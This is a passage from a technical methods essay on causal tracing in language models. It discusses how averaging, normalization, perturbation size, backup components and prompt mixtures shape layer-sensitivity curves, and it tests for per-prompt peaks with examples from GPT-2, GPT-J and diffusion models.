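The metric affects which token supplies the maximum. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times the total at the middle subject tokens if measured by probability, but only 1.22 times if measured by logit difference. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the token in advance, as Hase and colleagues did when they repeated their analysis using only the last subject token. Their conclusion about editing did not change, but the repeated analysis did not test the width of the curves.

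### Dividing by the gap

Corruption costs some prompts much more probability than others. To put them on one scale, Hase and colleagues divide each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means that restoration did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back all of the lost probability. The gap is the same at every layer for a given prompt, so dividing by a positive gap changes the height of that prompt's curve but not its width or the layer where it peaks. Dividing can change the width and peak layer of the average curve, because it changes how much each prompt contributes to the average.

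Suppose corruption lowers the right answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.10 on one prompt, and restoring layer 10 brings it back to 0.70. On a second prompt, corruption lowers it from 0.12 to 0.02, and restoring layer 20 brings it back to 0.11. On each prompt, restoring any other layer has no effect. The average gain in probability is 0.30 at layer 10 and 0.045 at layer 20, so the second prompt's peak is barely visible, even though restoring layer 20 recovered nearly all of the probability lost on that prompt. Dividing each gain by the drop that corruption caused gives peaks of 0.75 and 0.90, and the average is then 0.375 at layer 10 and 0.45 at layer 20.

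On a third prompt, corruption lowers the probability only from 0.31 to 0.30, and measurement noise adds 0.02 at layer 28. Dividing by the 0.01 gap turns that noise into an effect of 2. The average over the three prompts is then highest at layer 28, even though the effect there is only noise.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for such prompts among 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Corrupting the subject raised the right answer's probability in 22 of them and lowered it by less than 40% in another 37. Some of the prompts make the answer predictable without the subject. One ends with "the sport of ice", and the next word is "hockey". When corruption raises the probability, the gap is negative, and dividing by it turns the curve upside down, so its lowest point becomes its peak. Saynova and colleagues divide by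 the gap's absolute value, which prevents the reversal, but some of their values still fell above 1 or below −1.

As when scaling curves by their own totals, the simplest protection is to leave some prompts out, here those with a gap below a minimum set in advance. Li and Janson instead divide the average loss by the average gap. This ratio is stable, but prompts with large gaps again get most of the weight.

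### Matching the size of the perturbation

When an intervention pushes a model's state in some direction, the size of the push at each layer can affect the shape of the curve. For example, moving the state halfway towards its value in another run pushes later layers further if the two runs are further apart there, which tilts the curve towards those layers.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, controlled for this in the 64-layer Qwen3-32B. They took 72 cases in which rewording a multiple-choice question changed the model's answer from right to wrong. At the last token of the reworded question, they moved the model's state towards its state on the original question. For each case, they used the same step length at all six layers tested, equal to half the smallest distance between the two states at those layers. The smallest distance was always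 at layer 40.

| Layer | Mean gain in the right answer's logit over its strongest rival |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.023 |
| 48 | 0.038 |
| 50 | 0.155 |
| 52 | 0.269 |
| 54 | 0.465 |
| 56 | 0.417 |

With equal steps, the longer distances at later layers cannot explain the rise. The fall after layer 54 is small (0.049, 95% interval 0.007 to 0.096).

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues moved the state halfway at layer 54, and the gain was 2.153. The matched step at layer 40 was already halfway, so its gain of 0.023 would be the same under either rule. Without matching, layer 54 would therefore have looked about 94 times as effective as layer 40, instead of 20 times. The direction of the step also mattered, since random steps of the same length as the halfway step gained only 0.013 on average.

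It is also fair to make each step the same fraction of the state's length. A researcher might prefer this if states are longer at later layers, because a step of fixed length is a smaller relative change there. Steering vectors computed separately for each layer can also differ in length, so applying them all at the same strength $\alpha$ moves the state further at some layers than at others.

### Backup between layers

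A curve can be low because the model does not use those layers, or because other layers make up for whichever one the researcher breaks. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give an exact account of the problem. Let $B$ be the loss from breaking a component in a clean run, and $R$ the gain from restoring it in a corrupted run. Then

$$B = R + I$$

where $I$ is the interaction: how much the component's effect changes when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one. If $I$ is negative, the component matters less when everything else is working. They prove that $I$ is zero if the effects of the component and of everything that bypasses it simply add, which is uncommon in a real language model.

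They measured this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of John-and-Mary prompts. Restoring one name mover in layer 9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head, but breaking it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294. The interaction was −2.281. If a whole layer behaved like this head, a curve made by restoring would have a tall peak there, and a curve made by breaking would be nearly flat. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier finding that backup components make up for about 70% of a lost contribution, so some of the effect of breaking a component remains visible.

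The size of the interaction depends on how the prompt is corrupted. When the corrupted prompt differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, breaking and restoring ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced all the names in the John-and-Mary prompts, the correlation was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. The choice between breaking and restoring therefore matters less when the two prompts match closely, but a small change may leave some relevant components undetected.

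### Intervening on several layers at once

Redundancy means that several layers can each do a job that needs only one of them. It can look like a distributed effect, so it helps to work out what two layers would give in simple cases. Here 1 is the whole effect of the corruption:

| How the two layers contribute | Break one | Break both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
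| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When layers are redundant, restoring them one at a time gives a high plateau on a single prompt, even though the computation is not divided among them. Also breaking them one at a time identifies this simple case, but not every case. For example, if any two of three layers are enough to produce the answer, breaking or restoring just one has no effect. Both curves are then flat at zero, and an effect appears only when the researcher intervenes on two layers at once.

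Researchers therefore need joint interventions when the single-layer effects do not add up to the total. If breaking two layers together does more damage than the sum of breaking each, each layer can compensate for the loss of the other. If restoring two layers together recovers more than the sum of restoring each, each depends on the other, which is the pattern Zhang and Nanda found with their windows. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of layers, which may be too many to test on every prompt, but a researcher can divide a plateau into two or three blocks and test those separately and together.

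The interaction for a single component is only weak evidence of where its backup lies. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found four heads with negative interactions that seemed likely to be substitutes for the name movers, but for three of them, breaking the name movers changed the head's effect by no more than 0.02. Another head had a small interaction of −0.07, yet breaking the name movers raised its effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

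The joint test also has to be run on each prompt separately. Suppose half the prompts depend only on layer 12 and the other half only on layer 20. Breaking either layer alone then has an average effect of 0.5, and breaking both has an average effect of 1, exactly as if each layer supplied half the effect on every prompt.

### What to save for each prompt

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping all results in one large table, with a row for each intervention and a column for each metric. For per-prompt curves, the table should include:

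- the clean prompt, the corrupted version and the tokens that differ, or the random seed if the corruption is noise
- the logits and probabilities of the right and wrong answers in the clean and corrupted runs
- the same values after each intervention, for every layer and token, before taking a maximum or dividing by the gap
- the exact layers in each window, especially near the first and last layers
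- the length of the perturbation and of the state it changes, at every layer
- whether the intervention broke or restored the state, and the results of any joint interventions

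## Testing whether single prompts have sharp peaks

To show that the peaks in single prompts' curves are real, a researcher needs to measure how narrow each curve is and find the peak at the same layer in a second set of measurements. Checking whether the highest layer differs between prompts is not enough, because even a flat curve has a highest layer.

### Measures of depth and width

Two statistics describe a curve's depth. Peak depth is the layer with the largest effect. The centre of mass is the average layer, with each layer weighted by its effect:

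$$m_i = \frac{\sum_l l\, s_i(l)}{\sum_l s_i(l)}.$$

Two more describe its width. The width at half height is the number of layers whose effect is at least half the largest. The effective number of layers uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. If $p_i(l)$ is layer $l$'s share of the prompt's total effect, then

$$N_i = \exp\!\left(-\sum_l p_i(l)\,\ln p_i(l)\right).$$

When $n$ layers have equal effects and the others have none, $N_i$ is exactly $n$.

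The table below gives all four statistics for three noiseless curves in a 32-layer model. The narrow curve comes from the 32-layer example and peaks at layer 12. The flat curve has an effect of 0.18 at every layer. The two-peaked curve has two peaks with the narrow curve's shape, at layers 10 and 22.

| Statistic | Narrow | Flat | Two-peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak depth | 12 | any layer | 10 or 22 |
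| Centre of mass | 12 | 16.5 | 16 |
| Width at half height | 3 | 32 | 6 |
| Effective number of layers | 6.2 | 32 | 12.4 |

All four measures make sense for the narrow curve. The effective number is larger than the width at half height because it also counts the tails. For the flat curve, both widths are right and the centre of mass is the middle of the model, but the peak depth is arbitrary because all 32 layers tie. Common software returns the first layer in a tie. With even slight noise, each layer is equally likely to be the highest.

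The two-peaked curve is harder to summarize. Its centre of mass is at layer 16, where the effect is practically zero, and its peak depth is 10 or 22 depending on a trivial difference in height between the peaks. Its width at half height is 6 if we count every layer that qualifies, but 3 if we count only the unbroken run around the highest layer. The effective number is 12.4, the same as for a single bump twice as wide as the narrow curve, because entropy ignores the order of the layers. No single statistic identifies this shape, so plotting a sample of the curves is also worthwhile.

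Noise affects the four statistics differently. A language model gives essentially the same result each time it runs on the same input, so noise here means variation between measurements that should agree, such as those made with different random corruptions of one prompt. Suppose this noise is independent at each layer, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The peak depths of prompts with flat curves then scatter over the whole model, with a standard deviation of 9.2 layers, and a histogram of them could easily be mistaken for evidence of shifted peaks. The centres of mass of the same prompts vary by only 0.9 layers. For prompts with narrow curves that peak between layers 8 and 24, both statistics vary by about 5 layers. A wide spread of peak depths combined with nearly identical centres of mass may therefore mean that the curves are flat.

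Noise can make a flat curve look sharper than a narrow one when sharpness is measured by width at half height. On a noisy flat curve, noise inflates the highest value, and about half the layers fall below half of it. The unbroken run of layers above that level around the peak averages about 2.5 layers, compared with 3.4 for the narrow curve with the same noise. The effective number of layers still ranks the two curves correctly, though researchers have to set negative effects to zero before calculating it. Noise raises it from 6 to about 11 for the narrow curve and lowers it from 32 to about 27 for the flat one.

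### Aligning curves on their own peaks

If each prompt has a narrow peak at a different depth, a researcher can line the peaks up before averaging by shifting each curve so that its highest layer is at position 0. In the 32-layer example without noise, this removes the plateau of 0.18, and the average has the same shape as a single prompt's curve, with a height of 0.8.

Flat curves also produce a peak when aligned this way. The largest of 32 independent noise values averages 2.07 standard deviations above zero, or about 0.21 when the standard deviation is 0.1. Alignment puts this value at position 0 for every prompt, so flat curves with a height of 0.18 average to 0.39 there and 0.17 everywhere else. (The second set of prompts in the 32-layer example has shoulders at either end, so fewer layers are likely to be the highest and the false peak is about 0.35.) Adding prompts narrows the confidence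 band around the false peak but doesn't lower it. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, flat curves at 0.18 would give an aligned peak of 0.80, as high as the real one.

The width of a peak in the aligned average can help show whether it is real. When noise is independent from layer to layer, a false peak is exactly one layer wide, whereas the real peak in the example still has an effect of 0.64 one layer away. But noise is often similar at neighbouring layers. Adjacent positions of a ten-layer tracing window share nine restored layers, so a random fluctuation at one position probably appears at the next as well, which makes the false peak wider too.

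### Finding the peak on one half and reading it on the other

The false peak arises because the same measurements choose the layer and supply its height. Separating the two jobs removes it:

1. Measure each prompt's curve several times, with different random corruptions or different paraphrases, and divide the measurements at random into two halves.
2. Average the measurements within each half, layer by layer, to get two curves for the prompt.
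3. Find the highest layer on one curve.
4. Read the effect at that layer, and at the layers around it, from the other curve. This is the held-out half.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results.
6. Average over prompts, with each prompt's chosen layer at position 0.

Suppose the noise within each half has a standard deviation of 0.1. For flat prompts, the layer chosen in step 3 is no better than any other, so the held-out effect is 0.18 both at position 0 and around it. For prompts with shifted peaks, the effect at position 0 is about 0.77, slightly below 0.80 because noise sometimes makes a neighbouring layer look highest. If 0.1 is instead the noise in all the measurements combined, each half has noise of 0.14 and the held-out height is about 0.74, still far above the plateau.

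The two halves also give two estimates of each prompt's peak depth. In the example, these differ by at most one layer for about 98% of the narrow prompts and 9% of the flat ones.

An intermediate average held-out height, such as 0.47, could mean that half the prompts have sharp peaks and half are flat, or that every prompt has a moderate peak. A histogram of the held-out heights would distinguish these cases. With noise of 0.1, the heights for sharp prompts (0.77) and flat prompts (0.18) are about six standard deviations apart, so a mixture would form two separate groups.

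The choice between random corruptions and paraphrases changes what the test can detect. Suppose each wording of a question has a sharp peak, but the peak moves when the wording changes. Averaging several paraphrases then produces a plateau, just as averaging over prompts does, and the held-out height is low. Splitting random corruptions of one wording would reveal the peak. If the held-out height is high for corruptions and low for paraphrases, peak depth depends on the wording as well as on the fact or task.

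The same selection inflates the gap that Meng and colleagues found between the scores at each statement's best layer and the peak of the averaged curve. Measuring the scores again at those same layers, with new random corruptions, would show how much of the gap is real.

### Learning curves aligned backwards

Psychologists have used alignment for decades. To make a backward learning curve, a method Smith and Ell credit to Hayes, the researcher finds the block of trials in which each person reached a set standard, labels it block 0, and averages accuracy across people at each block before and after it. Smith and Ell's standard was at least five correct answers out of six (83%), which the learner had to maintain over later blocks.

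This rule can exaggerate the jump in accuracy. If a learner had scored five out of six in the block just before block 0, that block would have counted as the start of the successful run, so only lower scores can appear there and only high scores can appear just after. To measure this effect, Smith and Ell simulated 676 learners with preset true accuracies before and after the jump, ran each one 10,000 times, and applied the same alignment. Simulated learners who scored like the human participants, with about 55% correct before the jump and 96% after, had true accuracies of about 56% and 96%, so almost all of the human jump was real.

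A researcher who has too few measurements to split can similarly simulate flat layer-sensitivity curves with the noise level of the real data, align them, and compare their peaks with those in the real data. In the example, an aligned height of 0.8 would be far above the 0.39 that noise produces, while a height of 0.4 would be no evidence of a peak. The simulation needs a good estimate of the noise, including how similar it is at neighbouring layers.

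Choosing the alignment point from different data also avoids the artifact. Moore and Kuchibhotla suggest aligning animals' neural recordings at the point where each animal's behaviour reaches a criterion. Random noise in the recordings cannot then create a peak at position 0, because the choice of that point doesn't depend on the recordings.

### Ramps or steps

Researchers can also fit competing models to each curve and see which fits better. It can be hard to settle a question this way, as the dispute over neurons in the monkey parietal cortex shows.

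Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, studied 40 neurons whose average firing rate ramped up or down as a monkey judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They fitted each neuron with a stepping model, in which the rate jumps once per trial, and a ramping model, in which the rate drifts with random variation until it reaches an upper limit. When they aligned the trials on the jumps inferred by the stepping model, the average showed an abrupt step. They pointed out that this did not rule out ramping, so they compared the models using a formal measure that penalizes complexity. The comparison favoured stepping for 31 of the 40 neurons.

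The averages alone could hardly have separated the models, because the stepping model explained 94% of the variance in average firing rates and the ramping model 78%. The variance between trials was more informative, as the stepping model predicted some of it, with an $R^2$ of 0.40, while the ramping model had an $R^2$ of −0.49, worse than predicting a constant variance.

Shadlen and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair because the jump could come at any time, while the ramp had to start at a fixed time. Latimer and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* that the criticism concerned extrapolations they had not made in their report.

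Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found another problem. In the ramping model, a falling rate could continue almost to zero, whereas real neurons keep firing occasionally. They simulated ramping neurons and ran the original comparison, which correctly favoured ramping in all but one of the data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, although every rate still followed a ramp.

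Zoltowski et al. (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, gave the ramping model a non-zero baseline and a nonlinear output. Four members of this team had also worked on the 2015 paper. The improved model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. But for many neurons, the fitted ramps had so much random variation that they were harder to distinguish from steps.

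*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* used recordings of up to 203 neurons at once, which allowed a different test. If the signal drifted gradually and randomly, its variance between trials should grow over time, and its early and late values should be correlated. Both patterns were close to the prediction. Individual neurons could still in principle behave differently from the population, as Talluri and Nienborg (2024) note in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*.

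A comparison between flat and peaked models of layer-sensitivity curves could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the flat model requires an equal effect at all 32 layers, while the peaked model allows a bump of any width at any depth. A prompt with a constant effect from layer 8 to layer 24 and none elsewhere would fit the peaked model better, although it has no sharp peak. A safer method is to fit one family of curves whose width can vary freely, and to report the width. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* takes a similar approach to neurons, inferring the form of the dynamics from the data. Any method should first recover the right answer from simulated narrow and broad curves with the same baseline and noise as the real ones.

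There is also a simple test that needs neither a model nor a peak. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex* reports that a model of single trials predicted a neuron's spikes significantly better than its average firing rate for the same choice and difficulty. For prompts, a researcher can predict the held-out half of each curve in two ways: from the same prompt's other half, and from the average over all prompts. With noise of 0.1 in each half, the mean squared errors at layer 16 in the 32-layer example would be:

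| Prediction from | Shifted peaks | Identical flat curves |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt's other half | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| The average over all prompts | 0.079 | 0.010 |

The average is the better predictor when prompts have identical curves, because it has almost no noise, but it is much worse when their peaks are at different layers. The test shows only that prompts differ, so we still have to measure the width of their curves to show that they are narrow.

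### The peak depths of 652 facts

Hase and colleagues used per-prompt curves to test the common assumption that the best layer to edit a fact is the one where causal tracing locates it. They found the layer where the curve peaked for each of 652 facts in GPT-J. Many peaks were at layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that Meng and colleagues edit in this model (layers 4 to 9, counting from 1).

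The spread of these peaks is weaker evidence of shifted peaks than it may seem. Most of the curves were broad, partly because of the tracing window, and the location of a peak is least reliable when the curve is broad. Tracing each fact again with new random noise would show how many of the 652 peaks stay at the same layer.

Their main question was whether edits work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. They used ROME, the single-layer method from Meng and colleagues, to replace each fact with a false one, trying nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise:

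$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Then they tried to predict this score. The tracing effect at the edited layer explained 1.6% of its variance. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

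They concluded that tracing results are essentially unrelated to how well an edit works. They think causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, not where to edit the model to change its answer. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute.

### Can edits that nearly always work test a peak?

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer that Hase and colleagues tested except the last, layer 28. When almost every edit succeeds, there is little variation for the tracing effect to predict. The researchers had also tuned their editing methods to score high at layer 6, though no higher than 99%.

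The failure at layer 28 accounts for nearly all of the 94.7%. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the scores of all the edits had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Since the other layers averaged above 0.96, this much variation is possible only if the average at layer 28 was close to zero. ROME changes what the MLP adds at the last token of the subject, and a later attention layer has to carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. No layers come after layer 28, so edits there would be expected to fail. The contrast between 0.016 and 0.947 is therefore weak evidence on whether editing a fact at its own peak is better than editing it elsewhere in the first 25 layers.

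The broader conclusion doesn't depend on that contrast, because Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods, goals and scores. In several of these, the choice of layer explained much less, which left more variation for the tracing effect to explain:

| Edit and score | $R^2$ from layer | $R^2$ from layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, new answer, original wording | 0.947 | 0.948 |
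| ROME, new answer, paraphrases | 0.279 | 0.303 |
| ROME, answer from the corrupted run | 0.294 | 0.310 |
| Fine-tuning one layer to strengthen the right answer | 0.383 | 0.393 |
| Fine-tuning five layers to give the right answer despite a noisy subject | 0.634 | 0.666 |

The last of these tasks is the closest to causal tracing, because it uses the same noisy input and has the same target answer. It also shows the largest gain from tracing. Even there, the tracing effect explained less than 9% of the variation that the choice of layer left unexplained. Some of that variation may be unpredictable, and noise in the tracing effects would make any real relationship look weaker. But the gains are consistently small, including for the 74 facts with concentrated curves, where ROME's $R^2$ rose from 0.927 to 0.929.

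A held-out measurement with the original intervention directly tests whether a single prompt has a sharp peak. Editing is the wrong check because an edit can succeed far from a real peak, and edits that succeed at many layers do not show that the model spreads the fact over those layers.

### Selected traces

Single prompts can also mislead if we treat a few of them as representative of the rest. Meng and colleagues proposed that in factual recall, middle-layer MLPs act first, and attention in later layers then copies the fact to the end of the prompt. They supported this with both individual traces and averages over many statements.

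Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, found that the division was less stable than this suggests. One of the example traces that Meng and colleagues published shows MLP effects at both the early and late stages. When Niu and colleagues recalculated the averages for GPT-2 XL, they found the expected separation, but also a weaker MLP effect at the late stage. When they traced grammatical agreement instead of facts, the MLP effect for subject-verb agreement was strongest at layers 30 to 35, later than the attention effect, which peaked around layer 25.

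Niu and colleagues take the weak late MLP effect in the average as a sign that the example was not a negligible anomaly. The average supports this only in part, because it would look the same whether the late effect was small for every fact or large for a few facts and absent for the rest. The example would not be typical in either case. Measuring held-out heights at the late layers separately for each fact would show which case is closer to the truth and how many facts behave like the example.

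The same paper includes a statistic that could help with this. To measure how alike a set of $n$ patterns is, Niu and colleagues scale each pattern to length 1, put them side by side in a matrix and take its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. The similarity is then

$$R_1^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2 - 1}{n - 1},$$

which is 1 if all the patterns have the same shape and 0 if no two of them overlap. They used it for patterns of neurons, but it works equally well for layer-sensitivity curves. In the 32-layer example without noise, a large set of identical flat curves scores 1 and a large set with shifted peaks scores about 0.3. Noise of 0.1 lowers the score of curves that are flat at 0.18 to about 0.76, so a score somewhat below 1 does not show that the prompts differ.

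## Splitting prompts by a known difference

The simplest way to look for variation behind an averaged curve is to split the prompts by a known property, such as the type of answer, the model's confidence, or the prompt's wording or length, and average each group separately. If the groups' curves peak at different layers, the overall average was combining different curves. If they peak at the same layer, the prompts within each group may still differ from one another.

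### How a split changes the width

In the 32-layer example, suppose prompts asking for a place peak in layers 8 to 15 and prompts asking for a person peak in layers 16 to 24. Splitting the prompts by type of answer replaces the plateau at 0.18 with two narrower ones, at about 0.37 and 0.33. The split shows that the original plateau was a mixture, but each new plateau is still an average of narrow peaks at eight or nine different depths.

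The rule for widths shows how much the split has explained. If part $k$ supplies a share $q_k$ of the total effect and its averaged curve has centre $m_k$ and width $W_k$, then

$$W^2 = \sum_k q_k W_k^2 + \sum_k q_k (m_k - m)^2$$

where $m$ is the centre of the overall average. Here $W^2$ is 26.25. The distance between the two centres accounts for 18.0 of this, and 8.25 remains inside the parts. Only 2.25 of that remainder comes from the width of single prompts' curves. The other 6.0 comes from peaks that still differ in depth.

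As long as no effect is negative, the squared width that remains within the parts is an upper limit on the average squared width of the per-prompt curves. In the example, the split lowers this limit from a width of 5.1 layers to 2.9. A better choice of property could lower it further, but no split can set a minimum width or show that the curves of single prompts are broad. If a split leaves the limit unchanged, the chosen property may just be unrelated to depth.

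Small parts also differ by chance. In the example, the average peak depth of 20 randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of 1.1 layers, so two random groups of 20 would often be a layer or two apart. To check for this, the researcher can shuffle the labels many times and see how often a random split separates the parts at least as widely as the real one.

Choosing the property in advance is also important, because someone who tries 20 irrelevant properties, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that seems to matter. If the researcher thinks of a property only after seeing the curves, it needs to be tested on new prompts.

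The kind of token that comes next is a good candidate for splitting prompts. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), a probe converts the state at each layer into a prediction of the next token. Function words and punctuation became likely predictions at much earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives did. When a fact took several tokens to write, the first token appeared at a much later layer than the rest. These results are not layer-sensitivity curves, because the probe only reads the states.

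Splitting prompts by subject matter may be less useful. *Beyond Individual Facts* (2024) applied causal tracing to GPT models using a collection of 120,000 statements about 34 concepts. Similar areas of the models were important for related categories, but the paper found no clear sign that individual categories had their own regions.

### Recall and regurgitation in GPT-2 XL

An informal experiment with GPT-2 XL compared facts with strings that the model could recite. One group of prompts contained fragments such as ".co.", which the model continues with "uk", or the opening digits of pi. A second group contained stock English phrases, such as "From Wikipedia, the free", which continues with "encyclopedia". The third group required a fact, such as the name of the capital of Wales.

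For each prompt, the experimenter added noise to one token and traced the residual stream to find the layers where attention moves that token's information to the last token. On average, the transfer happened around layers 7 to 13 for the fragments, 15 to 22 for the stock phrases and 25 to 35 for the facts. An average over all three groups would have shown a gradual transfer across more than half of the model's 48 layers.

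The experiment used only about 40 prompts, or about 13 per group if the groups were equal. With that many prompts, a gap of about 20 layers between fragments and facts is unlikely to be noise. But the sample is too small to show how far the result extends to other phrases and facts, especially as the experimenter chose the prompts by hand. Some prompts, including ".co.", were also among the examples that first suggested the pattern, so the test was not fully independent.

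The split also doesn't show that recall itself causes the delay. The factual prompts tended to have more tokens between the noisy token and the end, and to be harder for the model. Spot checks suggested that this distance made little difference, but the experimenter examined the model's confidence much less thoroughly. The pattern held at several noise levels, although at the lowest level, restoration sometimes did harm and the scaled results became unreliable.

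The transfer is still spread over seven to eleven layers within each group. It was fairly sharp for ".co.", so at least part of that spread could come from prompts that switch at different layers, but we can't determine how much from the group averages.

### A peak that most of the prompts lack

Studies of factual recall usually keep the prompts that the model completes correctly, but a model can give the right answer without remembering the fact. It may, for example, assume that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. Saynova and colleagues built separate sets of prompts for four ways of arriving at a prediction:

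- **Exact recall:** the subject has a well-visited Wikipedia page, the prediction is correct and appears for at least five wordings of the prompt, and tests for shortcuts find none.
- **Heuristics:** the subject is invented, so the model can't have memorized anything about it, but one identifiable shortcut leads to a consistent prediction. GPT-2 XL makes "Hirashima Hideyoshi" a citizen of Japan.
- **Guesswork:** the subject is obscure, and the prediction is among the model's top three for only one wording.
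- **Generic text:** the prompt is the start of a Wikipedia sentence whose next word is an ordinary one, such as "the".

They traced 1,000 prompts of each kind in GPT-2 XL. Only exact recall had a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject, where Meng and colleagues had located factual recall. For guesswork and generic text, late layers at the last token of the prompt mattered most. For heuristics, no single token was decisive.

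They then traced a mixture of 330 exact-recall, 340 heuristics and 330 guesswork prompts. The average again peaked in the middle layers, although 67% of the prompts came from sets that didn't clearly show that peak.

Averaging can therefore make prompts without a peak appear to have one, as well as hide the peaks of prompts that do. Suppose that a third of the prompts have an effect of 0.6 at layer 17, and that all other effects, across every prompt and layer, are 0.05. The average at layer 17 is then 0.23, more than four times the level elsewhere, and it looks like a moderate peak common to all the prompts. The median at layer 17 is 0.05, the same as at every other layer.

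The median also helps interpret plateaus. In the 32-layer example, the median at layer 16 is 0.02 when prompts peak at different layers and 0.18 when every prompt has the same flat curve. A large gap between the mean and the median suggests that a minority of prompts accounts for most of the effect at that layer, though the minority may differ from layer to layer.

Saynova and colleagues also suggest comparing scaled and unscaled averages. They had divided each prompt's effects by its probability gap and capped the results at −1 and 1. Without this scaling, exact recall dominated the mixture and its peak was stronger. In a uniform set of prompts, the two averages should look much the same, so a difference between them suggests that the set is mixed. The comparison works only if the size of the gap is related to the shape of the curve. It would not reveal the mixture in the 32-layer example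 if every prompt had the same gap.

It is less certain that the original averages came from such a mixture. Saynova and colleagues checked 1,209 statements from Meng and colleagues' dataset and found possible shortcuts in 510. Another 478, or 40%, had popular subjects and no detected shortcut, so they may be cases of exact recall. The researchers couldn't identify guesses because the dataset has only one wording per fact. They don't treat their mixture as proof that the earlier results had the same cause.

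The four sets differ in more than how the model reaches its prediction. The heuristics prompts use invented names, for example, and the generic prompts have no fixed template. The exact-recall set for GPT-2 XL contains 1,322 prompts but only 191 distinct facts, so many of the 1,000 traces must come from rewordings of the same facts. Confidence intervals that treat the traces as independent would be too narrow.

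### Mixtures inside the four sets

The main results came from prompts where the model gave its prediction a relatively high probability. When Saynova and colleagues used low-probability prompts from the same sets, the effects at the last token were larger. They also split the heuristics prompts by type of shortcut. The last token mattered more when the wording of the prompt suggested the answer than when the person's name did. Each set was therefore still a mixture, despite its quite strict definition.

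They also tested whether a trace could identify the set a prompt came from. They trained a small neural network on 750 prompts from each set, giving it the effects at every layer for the first and last tokens of the subject and the last token of the prompt. It identified the set correctly for 72% of the held-out prompts in GPT-2 XL, 78% in Llama 2 7B and 74% in Llama 2 13B, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

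This is better evidence about single prompts than the four averages, because a difference between averages could come from a few unusual prompts. In GPT-2 XL, the network recognized 227 of 250 generic prompts, 184 heuristics prompts, 180 exact-recall prompts and 138 guesses. The score for exact recall may be too high, because if different wordings of the same fact appeared in both the training and test prompts, the network could have recognized the fact instead of the type of recall. This matters less for generic text, where every prompt came from a different Wikipedia page.

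The network could also tell the sets apart by the height of a curve or the token with the largest effect, so high accuracy doesn't show that the sets peak at different layers. Errors could reflect noise, imperfect labels or real overlap between the sets. Other methods group prompts by the measurements, without labels, as in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

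### Confidence in masked diffusion models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, split their prompts to defend an inference drawn from a diffuse average. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily in order. Its attention also runs in both directions, so the subject's tokens can receive information from the words that follow.

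Park and Jo compared two diffusion models with autoregressive models of similar size and equal depth. They paired LLaDA with LLaMA 3, and Dream with Qwen2.5. Dream's training started from Qwen2.5's weights. From a pool of 1,209 facts, they kept those that each model completed correctly. They ran causal tracing with noise on the subject and ten-layer windows for MLPs and attention, and expressed each effect as a share of the lost probability.

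In all four models, the averaged effect at the last subject token peaked in the early-to-middle layers. But the peaks in the diffusion models were, in their words, "weaker and more diffuse". One possible reason was confidence. Tracing tends to give sharper results for facts of which a model is sure, and LLaDA gave the right answer an average probability of 0.54, compared with 0.71 for LLaMA. Park and Jo therefore divided each model's facts into thirds by that probability and measured the peak of the averaged curve in each third:

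| Model | Least confident third | Middle third | Most confident third |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 72.6% | 65.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaDA 8B | 17.7% | 16.7% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0% | 68.9% | 77.0% |
| Dream 7B | 33.6% | 34.1% | 52.6% |

In every model, the peak was highest for the most confident third of prompts. It stayed in the same region, which Park and Jo define as the early-to-middle layers at the last subject token, but not necessarily at the same exact layer.

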